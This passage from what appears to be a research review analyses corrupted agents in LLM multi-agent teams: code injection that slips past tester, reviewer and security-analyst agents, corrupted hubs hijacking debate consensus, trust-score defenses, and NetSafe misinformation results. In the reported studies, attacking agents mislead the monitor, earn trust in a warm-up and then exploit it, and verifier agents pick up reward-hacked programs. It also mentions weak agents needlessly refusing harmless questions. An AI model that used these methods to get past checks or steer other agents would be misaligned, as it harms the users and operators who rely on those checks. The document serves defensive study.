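How much a checking agent helps depends on what it looks for and how capable it is. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025), in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*, compared four teams on the 164 HumanEval problems, running each setting three times. They added a harmful function to the coder's code, either once or every time the coder produced a new version. This resembles corrupting the coder, but no agent was corrupted, so the coder can still write clean code if someone sends the work back.

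The success rates in percent were:

| Team | Tampering | Code Llama 7B | Mistral 7B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coder only | Once or repeated | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Coder and tester | Once | 24 | 27 | 92 |
| Coder and tester | Repeated | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | Once | 20 | 22 | 1 |
| Coder, reviewer and tester | Repeated | 96 | 95 | 7 |
| Coder, tester and security analyst | Before the final check | 63 | 0 | 0 |

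A tester gave little protection when the coder was good. With GPT-4.1-mini, the code usually passed its tests on the first attempt, so the harmful function stayed. The two smaller models failed more often and had to rewrite the program, which accidentally removed the function. When the tampering was repeated, each rewrite contained the function again and the tester made no difference.

Adding a reviewer helped a lot with GPT-4.1-mini, although the reviewer's instructions were to check whether the code was correct and did not mention security. With the smaller models, a reviewer barely helped against repeated tampering.

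The 7% figure is the share of cases in which the reviewer approved the code in the last round, which is how Bowers and colleagues defined a successful attack on this team. Under repeated tampering, every version the reviewer saw contained the harmful function, so in the other 93% of cases it refused the code rather than approving a safe program.

The security analyst checked only the finished program and added one model call per problem. It caught every case of the basic attack with GPT-4.1-mini and Mistral, but with Code Llama it missed 63% and rejected about a quarter of the clean programs. Attacks designed to mislead the analyst succeeded up to 72% of the time with GPT-4.1-mini, 87% with Mistral and 88% with Code Llama.

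Tampering hardly affected the share of problems that the teams solved. With GPT-4.1-mini, every team of coder, tester and reviewer scored between 94% and 97%, with or without an attack. As in *Shadows in the Code*, measuring the drop in performance would have revealed almost none of the damage. Each problem required only one short function, and a harmful addition would be harder to spot in a project with many files.

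### Corrupted testers and reviewers

A checking agent can do harm by approving bad work, but the experiments above provide little evidence of how much. The closest evidence on testers comes from removing them. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on AI-written code, reports that removing the testing step from a pipeline called FlowGen raised the density of error-related warning signs in its code about eightfold. A corrupted tester that passed everything would remove the same protection and also falsely reassure the other agents.

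A misleading result from one check can weaken the next. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studied programs that pass an automatic evaluation without solving the problem. Separate verifier agents blocked most of these programs, but most verifiers accepted more of them after seeing that the programs had passed the evaluation. A tester's false pass could have the same effect on a reviewer that reads it, although the passes in this experiment came from an automatic evaluator.

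For a reviewer that can only approve or reject, the damage from approving everything has a limit. Suppose a sound coder gets 90% of programs right and a sound reviewer gets half of the remaining errors fixed. The team's score is 95%. If the reviewer starts to approve everything, the score falls to 90%, a loss of 5 points. In general, the loss is

(1 − s) × r

where s is the coder's accuracy and r is the share of its errors that the reviewer would have had fixed. With a corrupted coder that is right only 30% of the time, the same reviewer is worth 0.70 × 0.50 = 35 points. A corrupted reviewer of this kind is therefore much more dangerous alongside a weak or corrupted coder than alongside a good one.

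A reviewer that can demand changes has more power, because it can reject good code or ask for something harmful. Nöther and colleagues tested harmful requests in BAD-ACTS but did not measure how much broken code a corrupted reviewer would let through.

Other studies combine the reviewer with other roles. Wang and colleagues grouped AgentVerse's software reviewers with its testers and corrupted the whole phase. Huang and colleagues corrupted a critic only together with a solver, and Bappy and colleagues altered review verdicts only together with plans. None of these teams corrupted a code reviewer alone and then scored the finished program.

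McAllister and colleagues' version of MetaGPT would be a good place to test the effect of a corrupted quality engineer. The fixer that removed most of the damage there runs only if the quality engineer reports a problem, so a corrupted one could keep it from running by approving everything. If the engineer were corrupted too, the loss for the largest Qwen model should return to nearly 54 points. The loss should be small if only the quality engineer were corrupted, because the team with a sound engineer had few errors left to catch.

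## How much more does a corrupted hub cost than a corrupted leaf, and why?

In *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026), teams of six agents debated multiple-choice questions. A corrupted agent at the hub of a star network misled 65% of the other agents on average, compared with 24% for a corrupted leaf and 33% for a corrupted member of a fully connected team. Because all six agents had the same job, the gap shows the effect of position more clearly than a comparison of designers and coders would. The hub did not assign tasks or write the final answer, powers that make a corrupted orchestrator even more dangerous.

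To explain the gap, they used the Friedkin-Johnsen model, published in 1990 to describe how people in a group revise their opinions.

### The Friedkin-Johnsen model

In this model, an agent's belief is a set of probabilities over the possible answers. In each round, the agent mixes the belief it held before the discussion, its current belief and the beliefs of its neighbors:

new belief = γ × first belief + (1 − γ)α × current belief + (1 − γ)(1 − α) × neighbors' average

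Here γ is the agent's stubbornness, or attachment to its first belief, and α is how firmly it holds its current belief. The neighbors' average is weighted by attention. An attention weight is the share of an agent's attention that goes to a particular neighbor, and each agent's weights add up to 1.

With γ = 0.2 and α = 0.75, for example, the new belief is 20% first belief, 60% current belief and 20% neighbors' average. Suppose the agent's first belief in a wrong answer is 0, while its neighbors' beliefs stay fixed at 1. The agent's belief in the wrong answer rises to 0.20 after one round, 0.32 after two and 0.39 after three, and it settles at 0.50. The final value depends only on the first belief and the neighbors' average, which have equal weight here.

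For any values, the belief settles at

settled belief = (1 − ψ) × first belief + ψ × neighbors' average

where

ψ = (1 − γ)(1 − α) / [γ + (1 − γ)(1 − α)]

The agent's susceptibility, ψ, is the weight on its neighbors divided by the combined weight on its neighbors and its first belief.

If sound agents had no attachment to their first beliefs (γ = 0 and ψ = 1), a single agent that never changed its mind would convert everyone it could reach, directly or through others. It could do this from any position, but it would finish sooner from the hub. The difference between hub and leaf can therefore last only if sound agents keep some attachment to their first beliefs.

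### The attacker's share of the final opinion

Suppose the attacker is certain of a wrong answer and never changes its belief, while every sound agent starts with no belief in that answer and has the same susceptibility ψ. An agent that listens to others as well as the attacker gives the attacker a weight of w.

If the attacker is the hub, each leaf has no other neighbor, so its belief in the wrong answer settles at ψ.

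In a fully connected team, each sound agent listens partly to the attacker and partly to other sound agents, who end up with the same belief x as its own. This gives x = ψ[w + (1 − w)x], or

x = ψw / [1 − ψ(1 − w)]

If the attacker is a leaf, it can reach the other leaves only through the sound hub. The hub's belief h depends on the attacker and on the other leaves, whose belief is ψh. This gives h = ψ[w + (1 − w)ψh], or

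h = ψw / [1 − ψ²(1 − w)]

With six agents, a susceptibility of 0.5 and equal attention to every neighbor, w is 1/5 and the results are:

| Attacker's position | Sound agents' final belief in the wrong answer | Average of the sound agents | Average of all six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 0.50 each | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Fully connected team | 0.17 each | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Leaf of a star | 0.125 for the hub, 0.0625 for each other leaf | 0.08 | 0.23 |

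The last column gives the attacker's share, which Abedini and colleagues define as its weight in the average of all the agents' final beliefs. The attacker's own belief makes up a sixth of that average even if the attacker persuades nobody. Among the sound agents alone, a corrupted hub has nearly seven times the influence of a corrupted leaf.

A corrupted leaf is weak for two reasons. The hub divides its attention among five leaves, and each of the other leaves then gives only half its weight to what the hub believes. The order of the three positions is the same for every susceptibility and attention weight between 0 and 1, in any team of at least three agents. (The proof in the paper's appendix uses different expressions from the main text, but the order follows directly from the equations above.)

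The calculation also suggests that a corrupted hub does less damage when leaves have other sources. If the five leaves of the star also form a ring, each leaf receives messages from the hub and two other leaves. With equal attention, a corrupted hub then brings each leaf's belief in its answer to only 0.25, half as much as before. But the ring also makes a corrupted leaf more damaging, because two more agents receive its messages directly. The sound agents' average belief in its answer rises from 0.08 to 0.14. Both effects would apply to the wheel that Yu and colleagues seem to have tested.

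### Why a larger team does not dilute the hub

With susceptibility still at 0.5 and equal attention, the sound agents' average belief in the wrong answer changes with team size as follows:

| Agents in the team | Corrupted hub | Fully connected | Corrupted leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

In a fully connected team, each new uncorrupted agent helps the others resist the attacker. The attacker's total influence stays nearly constant, roughly equivalent to converting one agent completely, so its average influence on each member falls as the team grows. In a star, each leaf receives messages only from the hub, so a new leaf cannot help the others and gives a corrupted hub one more agent to mislead.

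If we count all the agents, including the attacker, a corrupted hub's share falls slightly as the team grows, from 0.63 with four agents to 0.56 with eight, because the attacker is a smaller part of a larger team. The hub's share never falls below ψ, while the shares of the other two attackers shrink toward zero.

This dilution depends on agents dividing their attention equally. If a persuasive attacker kept half of everyone's attention regardless of team size, its share in a very large fully connected team would be 0.33. A leaf that kept half of the hub's attention would have a share of 0.14.

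Abedini and colleagues also calculate when the attacker's share passes one half, which they call a hijacked consensus. In a team of six, a corrupted hub hijacks the consensus if the leaves' susceptibility is above 0.4. At a susceptibility of 0.5, a corrupted member of a fully connected team would need more than two-thirds of every colleague's attention to do the same. A corrupted leaf could not reach one half even if the hub listened to nobody else.

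### Testing the prediction on language models

The experiment used six language models, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, and all the agents in a team ran on the same model. The teams answered 100 questions from CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, and 100 from ToolBench, in which the agents choose the right software tool from five names. Each agent first answered alone, then discussed the question with its team for ten rounds, reporting its answer and its probabilities each time. The corrupted agent defended a randomly chosen wrong answer.

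Abedini and colleagues used only questions that all the sound agents got right at the end of a run without an attacker. They counted a successful attack for each sound agent that began with the right answer and finished with a wrong one. The rates are therefore shares of sound agents, and the closest figures from the opinion model are 0.50, 0.17 and 0.08.

Averaged over both question sets and four combinations of personality instructions for the sound agents, the success rates were, in percent:

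| Language model | Corrupted hub | Fully connected | Corrupted leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85 | 66 | 43 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 82 | 67 | 59 |
| Qwen3-235B | 68 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 65 | 9 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58 | 9 | 8 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 33 | 24 | 13 |
| All six | 65 | 33 | 24 |

With every language model, the attacker succeeded more often at the hub than at a leaf, but the size of the gap varied. Moving the attacker from a leaf to the hub multiplied its success rate by about 14 with GPT-5 mini and by only 1.4 with Ministral. Without an attacker, the average rate was about 4%, so ordinary changes in agents' answers explain little of this.

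In one run with Gemini, a corrupted leaf misled the whole team. The team had to choose a tool for sending a text message, and all five uncorrupted agents at first picked the one with "SMS" in its name. The corrupted leaf argued for a tool called petFood. The hub switched after one round, the remaining leaves followed a round later, and the team kept the wrong answer until the end.

The success rates need not match the beliefs in the opinion model, because an agent changes its answer only when another option becomes the most likely one. Suppose a sound agent starts with 80% on the right answer and 5% on each of the four others. It switches once the attacker accounts for more than 43% of its belief. With six agents and equal attention, a corrupted hub can reach that share if susceptibility is above 0.43. The threshold is 0.79 for an attacker in a fully connected team. For a corrupted leaf,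 it is 0.86 to convert the hub and 0.89 to convert the other leaves.

A team with a susceptibility of 0.6 would thus lose every leaf to a corrupted hub but no agents to an attacker in any other position, which resembles the results for GPT-5 mini. A highly susceptible team would be vulnerable to an attacker in any position, as Ministral's was.

A star is about as risky on average as a fully connected team when each of the six agents is equally likely to be corrupted, as might happen with an accidental fault. Using Abedini and colleagues' averages, the star's expected rate is (65 + 5 × 24)/6, or about 31%, compared with 33% for the fully connected team. They conclude that stars have a lower safety margin, which is right if an attacker can pick the hub. The comparison also varies by language model. The star has the lower expected rate with Gemini (50% against 66%), but the fully connected team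 does with GPT-5 mini (9% against 15%).

Adding agents helped least against a corrupted hub, as the opinion model predicts. When Abedini and colleagues increased the team from four agents to eight, the attacker's success rate generally fell in all three arrangements, but it fell most where the attacker was already weak.

### Where the opinion model fits and where it fails

The model closely fit the agents' reported probabilities. Abedini and colleagues measured the fit with R², the proportion of the variation in beliefs that the model accounts for. Average R² ranged from 0.851 to 0.982 across the language models and question sets. When they fitted the model to the discussion up to round 7 and used it to predict rounds 8 to 10, R² was between 0.766 and 0.968. The fit was loosest for Ministral in both tests.

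Predicting the last three rounds is an easy test because beliefs usually settle before round 10, as they did in the petFood run. The researchers also fitted γ, α and the attention weights to each discussion after it ended. A close fit therefore shows that the equations can describe a debate, but it does not show whether anyone could know an agent's susceptibility beforehand.

These values can also change from question to question for the same language model, as Bause, Niederle and colleagues (2026) found in *Multi-Agent Systems are Mixtures of Experts*, which studied debates between GPT-5.4 Mini agents. Influence went mainly to agents that were more confident than the others. A corrupted agent that always claims to be certain may therefore get more than an equal share of attention. If it got twice an equal share in the example above, the sound agents' belief in its answer would rise from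 0.17 to 0.29 in a fully connected team and from 0.08 to 0.14 with a corrupted leaf, but stay at 0.50 with a corrupted hub. This extra attention could partly explain why attackers away from the hub did better in the experiment than equal attention would suggest.

Fitted attention weights also combine the effects of the agents' own behavior and the graph in which researchers observed them, as *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) points out. Weights fitted on a star network may therefore not apply to the same agents in a fully connected team.

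Abedini and colleagues told the uncorrupted agents to be highly agreeable in half of the runs and moderately agreeable in the other half. (The results table labels this trait stubbornness, but it lists the highly stubborn attacker as "low", so it must measure agreeableness.) With GPT-5 mini, greater agreeableness raised a corrupted hub's success from 47% to 83%, but it lowered the attacker's success in a fully connected team from about 16% to 3%. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same reversal.

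The Friedkin-Johnsen equations with fixed attention weights cannot produce that reversal, because in them greater susceptibility always helps the attacker. A likely explanation is that an agreeable agent in a fully connected team goes along with the majority, which is right, while a leaf under a corrupted hub doesn't hear from the majority. If that is right, the hub's advantage comes partly from keeping the leaves from learning that their colleagues agree with them.

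*From Spark to Fire* instead models the spread as a contagion, in which an agent that relies on an error has a fixed chance of passing it to each neighbor in each round, and agents recover at a fixed rate. For a star, the best-fitting values were a 67% chance of transmission and no recovery. Without recovery, every agent eventually adopts the error wherever it starts, so corrupting the hub only makes it spread faster. In a star of six with these values, a permanently corrupted hub would spread the error to 67% of the sound agents after one round and 96% after three, compared with 13% and 82% for a corrupted leaf.

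The gap in the debates was still large after ten rounds, which favors the Friedkin-Johnsen model for agents that start with their own answers. The contagion model may better suit working teams, where one agent's output becomes the next agent's starting point and the recipient often has no earlier opinion.

### Can a leaf distrust its only neighbor?

The formula for a corrupted hub contains no attention weight because a leaf's only neighbor is the hub, which by definition receives all the attention the leaf gives to other agents. In theory, a defense that moves attention away from unreliable agents should therefore protect a fully connected team but not a star with a corrupted hub.

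Abedini and colleagues tested such a defense, in which the owner of the system scores each agent on questions with known answers and attaches the score to every message the agent sends. The other agents are told to give high scorers more influence. In the warm-up version, the owner scores the agents on ten questions and then freezes the scores. In the sparse version, every agent starts with the same score, and the owner updates the scores on a random fifth of the questions. A third version combines the two.

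The success rates below are percentages averaged over the three positions. In the last two columns, the attacker answers honestly during the warm-up.

| Language model | No defense | Sparse | Warm-up | Warm-up, honest start | Combined, honest start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 35 | 21 | 78 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22 | 5 | 3 | 61 | 8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 19 | 2 | 2 | 83 | 35 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9 | 2 | 2 | 95 | 15 |
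| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10 | 16 | 5 | 46 | 17 |

The paper gives no separate figures for the hub, but the averages set an upper limit. If the average over three positions is 2%, the rate at the hub is at most about 6%, which it would reach only if the other two rates were zero. With GPT-5 mini, a corrupted hub succeeded in 39% of cases without the defense, so the sparse version must have stopped most of its attacks. With Qwen3, the rate at the hub fell from about 52% to at most about 15%. The comparison is sound for these two language models because their undefended averages match the results by position, but Ministral's average does not (49% against about 67%).

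The defense therefore works against a hub, at least with some language models, probably because it tells each agent to rank all the agents, including itself, by trust. A leaf that sees a low score on the hub's messages can rank itself above the hub and keep its own answer. In the opinion model, this lowers the leaf's susceptibility without changing its attention weights.

Another result fits this reading. When Abedini and colleagues told moderately agreeable leaves to be more persuasive, a corrupted hub's success rate fell from 58% to 43%. The leaves could speak only to the hub, which never changed its mind, so they could not have persuaded anyone. The instruction probably made them hold more firmly to their own answers instead.

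The defense needs a system owner who knows the right answers to some questions and can label messages in a way the hub cannot alter. Real star networks often lack a channel for such labels, since information may reach the leaves only through the hub.

Frozen scores can also do more harm than having no scores. With GPT-OSS-120B, an attacker that earned trust during the warm-up then succeeded in 95% of cases on average. For the average to be that high, a corrupted leaf must have succeeded at least about 85% of the time, compared with 9% without the defense. The high score removed nearly all the protection that the leaf's position had given the team. Continuing to update the scores lowered the average to 15%, still above the 9% for a leaf without the defense.

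### One strong agent among six weak ones

A hub spreads good answers as well as bad ones. *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* tested this with teams of seven agents that had no special roles. One agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, and the other six ran on the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo. The paper calls these six malicious, though they were not trying to mislead anyone. The experiment compared placing the strong agent at the hub of a star network with placing it at a leaf.

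Each task had only ten questions, which the researchers chose to be easy for strong models and hard for weak ones. The table gives the percentage of all seven agents' answers that were right before and after discussion, and the percentage of questions the team jointly answered correctly.

| Task | Strong agent's position | Agents right before | Agents right after | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
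| Safety questions | Hub | 34.3 | 94.3 | 90 |
| Safety questions | Leaf | 22.9 | 34.3 | 10 |
| Arithmetic | Hub | 64.3 | 87.1 | 90 |
| Arithmetic | Leaf | 71.4 | 74.3 | 80 |

The team with a strong hub got nine of the ten safety questions right, while the team with a strong leaf got one, a large gap even for so few questions. On arithmetic, the team results differed by only one question, although individual answers improved by 23 points with a strong hub and 3 points with a strong leaf.

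All ten safety questions sounded alarming but were harmless, such as how to beat one's wife at checkers. A weak agent tends to refuse such questions when it should answer them. The result is therefore about needless refusals, and it is not evidence that a strong hub would stop a team from doing something dangerous.

The same paper proposes a decision method that can make the hub's position irrelevant to the team's result. Each agent gets a confidence score, compares it with its neighbors' scores, and adopts the answer of a more confident neighbor. The team then chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence.

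One version simply asks the agents how confident they are. The other uses a small classifier, trained to estimate from a language model's internal activity whether its answer is right. For the classifier version, the strong agent ran on Llama 3.1 and the six weak ones on Llama 3, both with 8 billion parameters. Only the strong agent was right at the start. The results were the same for arithmetic and safety questions:

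| Arrangement | Agents right after discussion | Strong agent plus its direct neighbors | Team right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star, strong agent at the hub | 7 of 7 | 1 + 6 | 100% |
| Fully connected | 7 of 7 | 1 + 6 | 100% |
| Chain, strong agent in the middle | 3 of 7 | 1 + 2 | 100% |
| Star, strong agent at a leaf | 2 of 7 | 1 + 1 | 100% |

Only the strong agent and its direct neighbors ever have the right answer, because an answer can travel only one step. In a team of 15, that means all 15 agents have it when the strong agent is the hub and 2 have it when the strong agent is a leaf, which is what the experiment found. These figures depend on the number of links and are little evidence of how persuasive the agents are.

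A weak agent at the hub leaves a much larger share of members wrong than one at a leaf, but its position makes no difference to the team's joint answer. Even when a weak agent held the hub and five of the seven members ended up wrong, the joint answer stayed right. The final step compares all the agents' answers without passing them through the hub, so the team takes the most confident agent's answer wherever that agent sits in the network.

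This depends on confidence being a good guide to who is right. When the agents reported their own confidence and a weak agent was at the hub, the share of right answers on the safety questions fell from 17% to 4%, and the team got only two of the ten questions right. Even with a strong agent at the hub, it got three. The classifier did much better, but its tests used weak agents that made honest mistakes. An agent set on defending a wrong answer might produce different internal signals.

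### Hubs in networks of thousands

We can infer little from star networks of six or seven agents about large populations, where many agents are well connected but none is the only link between the others. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) simulated networks of 10,000 agents playing a naming game. In each round, pairs of agents try to choose the same word from two options, and each agent remembers its last five encounters. Running a language model for every choice would have been too expensive, so the agents drew their choices from probabilities that earlier researchers had extracted from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

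After the population had settled on one word, Passaro and colleagues made some agents use the other word permanently. They then measured how many of these committed agents it took to have an even chance of changing everyone's choice. The medians over all language models, word pairs and directions of change were:

| Position of the committed agents | Very uneven network | Nearly even network |
|---|---|---|
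| Best-connected agents | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Random | 16.0% | 12.8% |
| Least-connected agents | 34.9% | 15.4% |

The order held in every condition, though sometimes with ties. Some conventions were so fragile that position hardly mattered. With Llama, between 1 and 32 committed agents out of 10,000 could overturn the convention for six of nine word pairs when the population had settled on the word it was less inclined to choose. Poorly connected agents overturned some other conventions only when the whole population was committed.

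Well-connected agents are powerful here because they take part in more conversations. Their neighbors hear many other agents, unlike the leaves of a star, which hear only the hub. In the very uneven network, the average agent has 8.6 links, while the best-connected 2.5% have about 55 each. That group fills 0.025 × 55/8.6, or about 16%, of all places in conversations. A random 16% of agents fills about the same share, and the least-connected 35%, with four or five links each, fill about 17%.

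The same calculation for the nearly even network gives about 13% in all three cases. These figures are rough because the medians combine very different conditions, but they suggest that the attacker needs about the same share of the conversations wherever it places its agents. In the very uneven network, the attacker can get that share by placing its agents at the hubs, using about a thirteenth as many as it would need at the edge.

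## Why do studies disagree about chains and fully connected teams?

Chains did worst in the six-framework study by Huang and colleagues, where linear teams lost 23.7 points on average, but best in *NetSafe*, where Yu and colleagues tracked the spread of misinformation. The word "chain" means different things in the two studies. Huang and colleagues corrupted the coder in a one-way pipeline and scored the finished work. Yu and colleagues corrupted the agent at one end of a line, let neighbors talk back and forth, and averaged the answers of the other five agents.

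### What NetSafe measured

Each team had six agents running on GPT-4o-mini, one of which defended a wrong answer throughout. Every agent answered alone in the first of ten rounds. In each later round, each agent read its neighbors' latest answers and reasons, then updated its own. The questions were 153 true-or-false factual statements, 127 multiple-choice common-sense questions and 113 math word problems. Yu and colleagues ran everything three times and averaged the accuracy of the five uncorrupted agents.

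They usually compare the last round with the first. Their appendix also reports the same teams without an attacker, which makes it possible to calculate the performance drop in the last round:

| Topology | Facts, first round | Facts, last round | Drop, facts | Drop, common sense | Drop, mathematics | Drop, facts, two attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 93.5 | 84.2 | 9.5 | 0.4 | 3.9 | 12.3 |
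| Cycle (a chain with its ends joined) | 93.9 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 2.9 | 4.9 | 20.1 |
| Tree | 93.9 | 75.0 | 17.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 | 29.2 |
| "Star" | 95.0 | 66.8 | 26.1 | 13.1 | 4.6 | 35.9 |
| Fully connected | 94.1 | 80.4 | 13.1 | 5.5 | 3.5 | 35.0 |

Yu and colleagues conclude that more connected teams are more vulnerable. The results with one attacker don't fit that, because the fully connected team has the most links but lost only half as much on facts as the star. The conclusion fits better with two attackers, because adding the second nearly tripled the fully connected team's loss but raised the chain's by less than three points.

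On mathematics, the ranking by final accuracy changes completely. The fully connected team finished first with 85.8% and the tree last with 83.0%. But every layout lost between 3.5 and 4.9 points, so the layout made little difference to the damage. Part of the fully connected team's lead comes from discussion, which, without an attacker, raised its accuracy by 2.5 points and the chain's by only 0.6. Chance may explain the rest, because Yu and colleagues report a variance between runs of about 0.001. If they measured accuracy from 0 to 1, that is a standard deviation of about three points, as large as the whole spread between the five layouts.

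Facts were probably the easiest target because an agent without a search tool cannot check them. In one run with two attackers, the agents had to judge the statement that, according to the first law of thermodynamics, energy cannot be created or destroyed. An attacker called this misleading because it leaves out that energy changes form. By the fourth round, a sound agent had accepted the objection and changed its answer to "false", which it kept to the end.

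Other agents could also persuade the attackers. In the 2024 preprint, Yu and colleagues report that the attacker's own accuracy on facts rose to about 50% in the chain, the cycle and the star. An attacker that stuck to its wrong answers might therefore have done more damage.

Attackers that tried to spread stereotypes instead of false facts had almost no effect. With one attacker, the uncorrupted agents finished with at least 99.8% accuracy in every layout, and in the fully connected team they raised the attacker's own accuracy from 4.7% to 22.8%. This result depended on the model, however. With Llama 3.1 70B, accuracy on the same statements fell from about 96% to 69% in the chain and 70% in the fully connected team.

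The damage from false facts also depended on the model. With Claude 3 Haiku, accuracy on facts fell from 78% to 29% in the chain, from 77% to 19% in the fully connected team and from 76% to 9% in the star. The chain was still best and the star still worst, but every team scored well below the 50% expected from guessing.

### Where the attacker sat

The five layouts differ in more than their links, because the attacker did not hold a comparable position in each. This can be recalculated from a table in which Yu and colleagues list graph measures for each team. One is the attacker's eigenvector centrality, which is high for an agent whose neighbors are themselves well connected. In a chain of six, the agent in place k has a centrality of

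sin(kπ/7) / √3.5

which is 0.232 at either end, 0.418 one place in and 0.521 in the middle. The published value is 0.232. The same calculation for the other layouts gives:

| Topology | Published value | Position with that value | Values elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 0.232 | Either end | 0.418, 0.521 |
| Cycle | 0.408 | Any | – |
| Tree | 0.512 | Root | 0.602 and 0.372 in the middle row, 0.316 and 0.195 at the bottom |
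| "Star" | 0.544 | Hub of a wheel | 0.375 on the rim |
| Fully connected | 0.408 | Any | – |

The hub of a plain star would have a centrality of 0.707, so the published value of 0.544 is further evidence that the "star" was a wheel.

Another measure in the table, the share of shortest paths that start at the attacker or pass through it, gives the same answer. The tree has 30 shortest paths, counting both directions between every pair of agents. Of these, 5 start at the root and 12 pass through it, so the share is 17/30, or 0.567, which matches the published value. The hub of a wheel gives 0.500, which also matches the published value, whereas the hub of a plain star would give 0.833.

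Yu and colleagues confirm the positions in the appendix, where they move the attacker and label the original runs "first node" for the chain, "root" for the tree and "center" for the star. So they compared a chain corrupted at its most isolated point with a wheel corrupted at its most connected point.

The Friedkin-Johnsen model from the previous section can estimate how much this matters. With a susceptibility of 0.5 and equal attention to every neighbor, the sound agents' average belief in the wrong answer settles at:

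| Topology | Attacker's position | Average belief |
|---|---|---|
| Chain | End | 0.07 |
| Chain | Next to the end | 0.17 |
| Chain | Middle | 0.16 |
| Cycle | Any | 0.15 |
| Tree | Root | 0.17 |
| Fully connected | Any | 0.17 |
| Wheel | Rim | 0.14 |
| Wheel | Hub | 0.25 |

For the attacker positions that Yu and colleagues used, the model predicts the least damage in the chain, the most in the wheel and similar amounts in the other three networks. The drops on facts and common sense roughly follow this pattern. The chain still has the least predicted damage and the wheel the most at susceptibilities of 0.2 and 0.8. But if the attacker sits anywhere inside the chain, the model predicts about as much damage as in a fully connected team.

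The model may also explain why a second attacker did little further damage to the chain. Yu and colleagues corrupt the first two agents in the numbering in their case studies with two attackers. If they did the same in the chain, the attackers were next to each other at one end, and still only one uncorrupted agent received messages directly from an attacker, whereas every uncorrupted agent in the fully connected team received messages from both. Adding the second attacker raises the predicted belief from 0.07 to 0.09 in the chain and from 0.17 to 0.29 in the fully connected team.

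The direct test supports this explanation less well. Yu and colleagues moved the attacker in three of the layouts, using the common-sense questions, and measured accuracy in the last round:

| Topology | Original position | New position | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | First agent | Second agent | 65.4 | 67.5 |
| Tree | Root | Left child of the root | 57.5 | 58.0 |
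| "Star" | Center | Rim | 53.5 | 55.5 |

The model predicts more damage after the move in the chain and the tree, but accuracy rose slightly in both. Only the star changed in the predicted direction. These differences may be noise, because they are small and accuracy in the second chain run jumped by five points between two consecutive rounds. The common-sense questions were also a poor test of the chain, which had lost almost no accuracy on them before the move.

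One result in the preprint suggests that distance from the attacker protected the far end of the chain. In the test on facts, the sixth agent was about 10 points less accurate in the cycle, where it sits next to the attacker, than in the chain, where it is five steps away. Yu and colleagues did not test a corrupted agent in the middle of the chain, so it is unknown whether that would remove the chain's advantage.

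### Four differences between the two studies

| | Linear teams in the six-framework study | Chain in *NetSafe* |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange | One way, with later agents working on what they receive | Both ways over ten rounds, after each agent has answered alone |
| Score | The finished product | The average of the five sound agents |
| Corrupted agent | The coder, with only a tester after it | The agent at one end |
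| Tasks | Code, arithmetic, translation, comparing chatbot answers | Facts, common sense, mathematics |

The direction of exchange matters because it determines whether an uncorrupted agent has other information to check a false message against. Unlike a tester in a pipeline, each agent in *NetSafe* has already answered the question itself, and every agent except the two at the ends of the chain hears from two neighbors. An uncorrupted agent can also send objections back toward the attacker.

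The score and the attacker's place are best considered together, because changing one can reverse the effect of the other. Take a one-way line of six agents whose last member delivers the answer. Suppose each sound agent accepts a false claim from the agent before it 60% of the time and otherwise corrects it for good. The results depend on who is corrupted:

| Corrupted agent | Final answer wrong | Sound agents misled |
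|---|---|---|
| First | 8% | 28% |
| Third | 22% | 24% |
| Fifth | 60% | 12% |
| Sixth | 100% | 0% |

Suppose a line has n agents, the corrupted one is in position k, and each later agent accepts the false claim from the agent before it with probability q. The final answer is then wrong with probability q^(n − k), and the expected share of uncorrupted agents misled is (q + q² + … + q^(n − k)) / (n − 1). Moving the corrupted agent toward the end of the line makes a wrong final answer more likely but leaves fewer agents to mislead. With q = 0.6 and n = 6, a study that corrupts the second-to-last agent and scores the final answer would report 60% damage, while a study of the same team that corrupts the first agent and counts the agents misled would report 28%.

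The tasks differ in how much damage one error does and how easily another agent can find it. The six-framework study showed that code is especially sensitive to a single error. A false fact spoils only one answer but is hard to refute by reasoning alone. In *NetSafe*, the relative fall in accuracy, averaged over the five layouts, was 18.2% for facts, 7.4% for common sense and 3.2% for mathematics. Yu and colleagues had not expected mathematics to be the least affected. A likely reason is that an agent can redo the steps and compare the result. Numerical tasks are not always safe, however, since arithmetic was the second most affected task in the six-framework study, where the questions contained hidden traps.

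Neither study varied these four features one at a time, but other experiments combine them differently, which gives some idea of how much each one matters.

### One-way chains in other experiments

Chataigner and colleagues also looked at how individual members' decisions changed, but they found the most change in one-way chains and cycles and the least in fully connected and partly connected teams. Their agents judged whether a person earns more than $50,000, will reoffend or will return to the hospital, with 1,000 cases for each task, and the researchers replaced selected answers with biased ones.

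Counting members instead of scoring a product therefore doesn't by itself make a chain look safe. The one-way links are a more likely cause of the difference from *NetSafe*. In a one-way chain, the agent just after the replaced answer receives only that answer, whereas an agent in a fully connected team of five receives it along with three others.

Results also depend on which agents a study averages over. Chataigner and colleagues leave out agents that the replaced answer could not have reached, while Yu and colleagues include every sound agent, however far from the attacker. In the one-way line above, a corrupted fifth agent misleads 12% of all sound agents but 60% of those after it.

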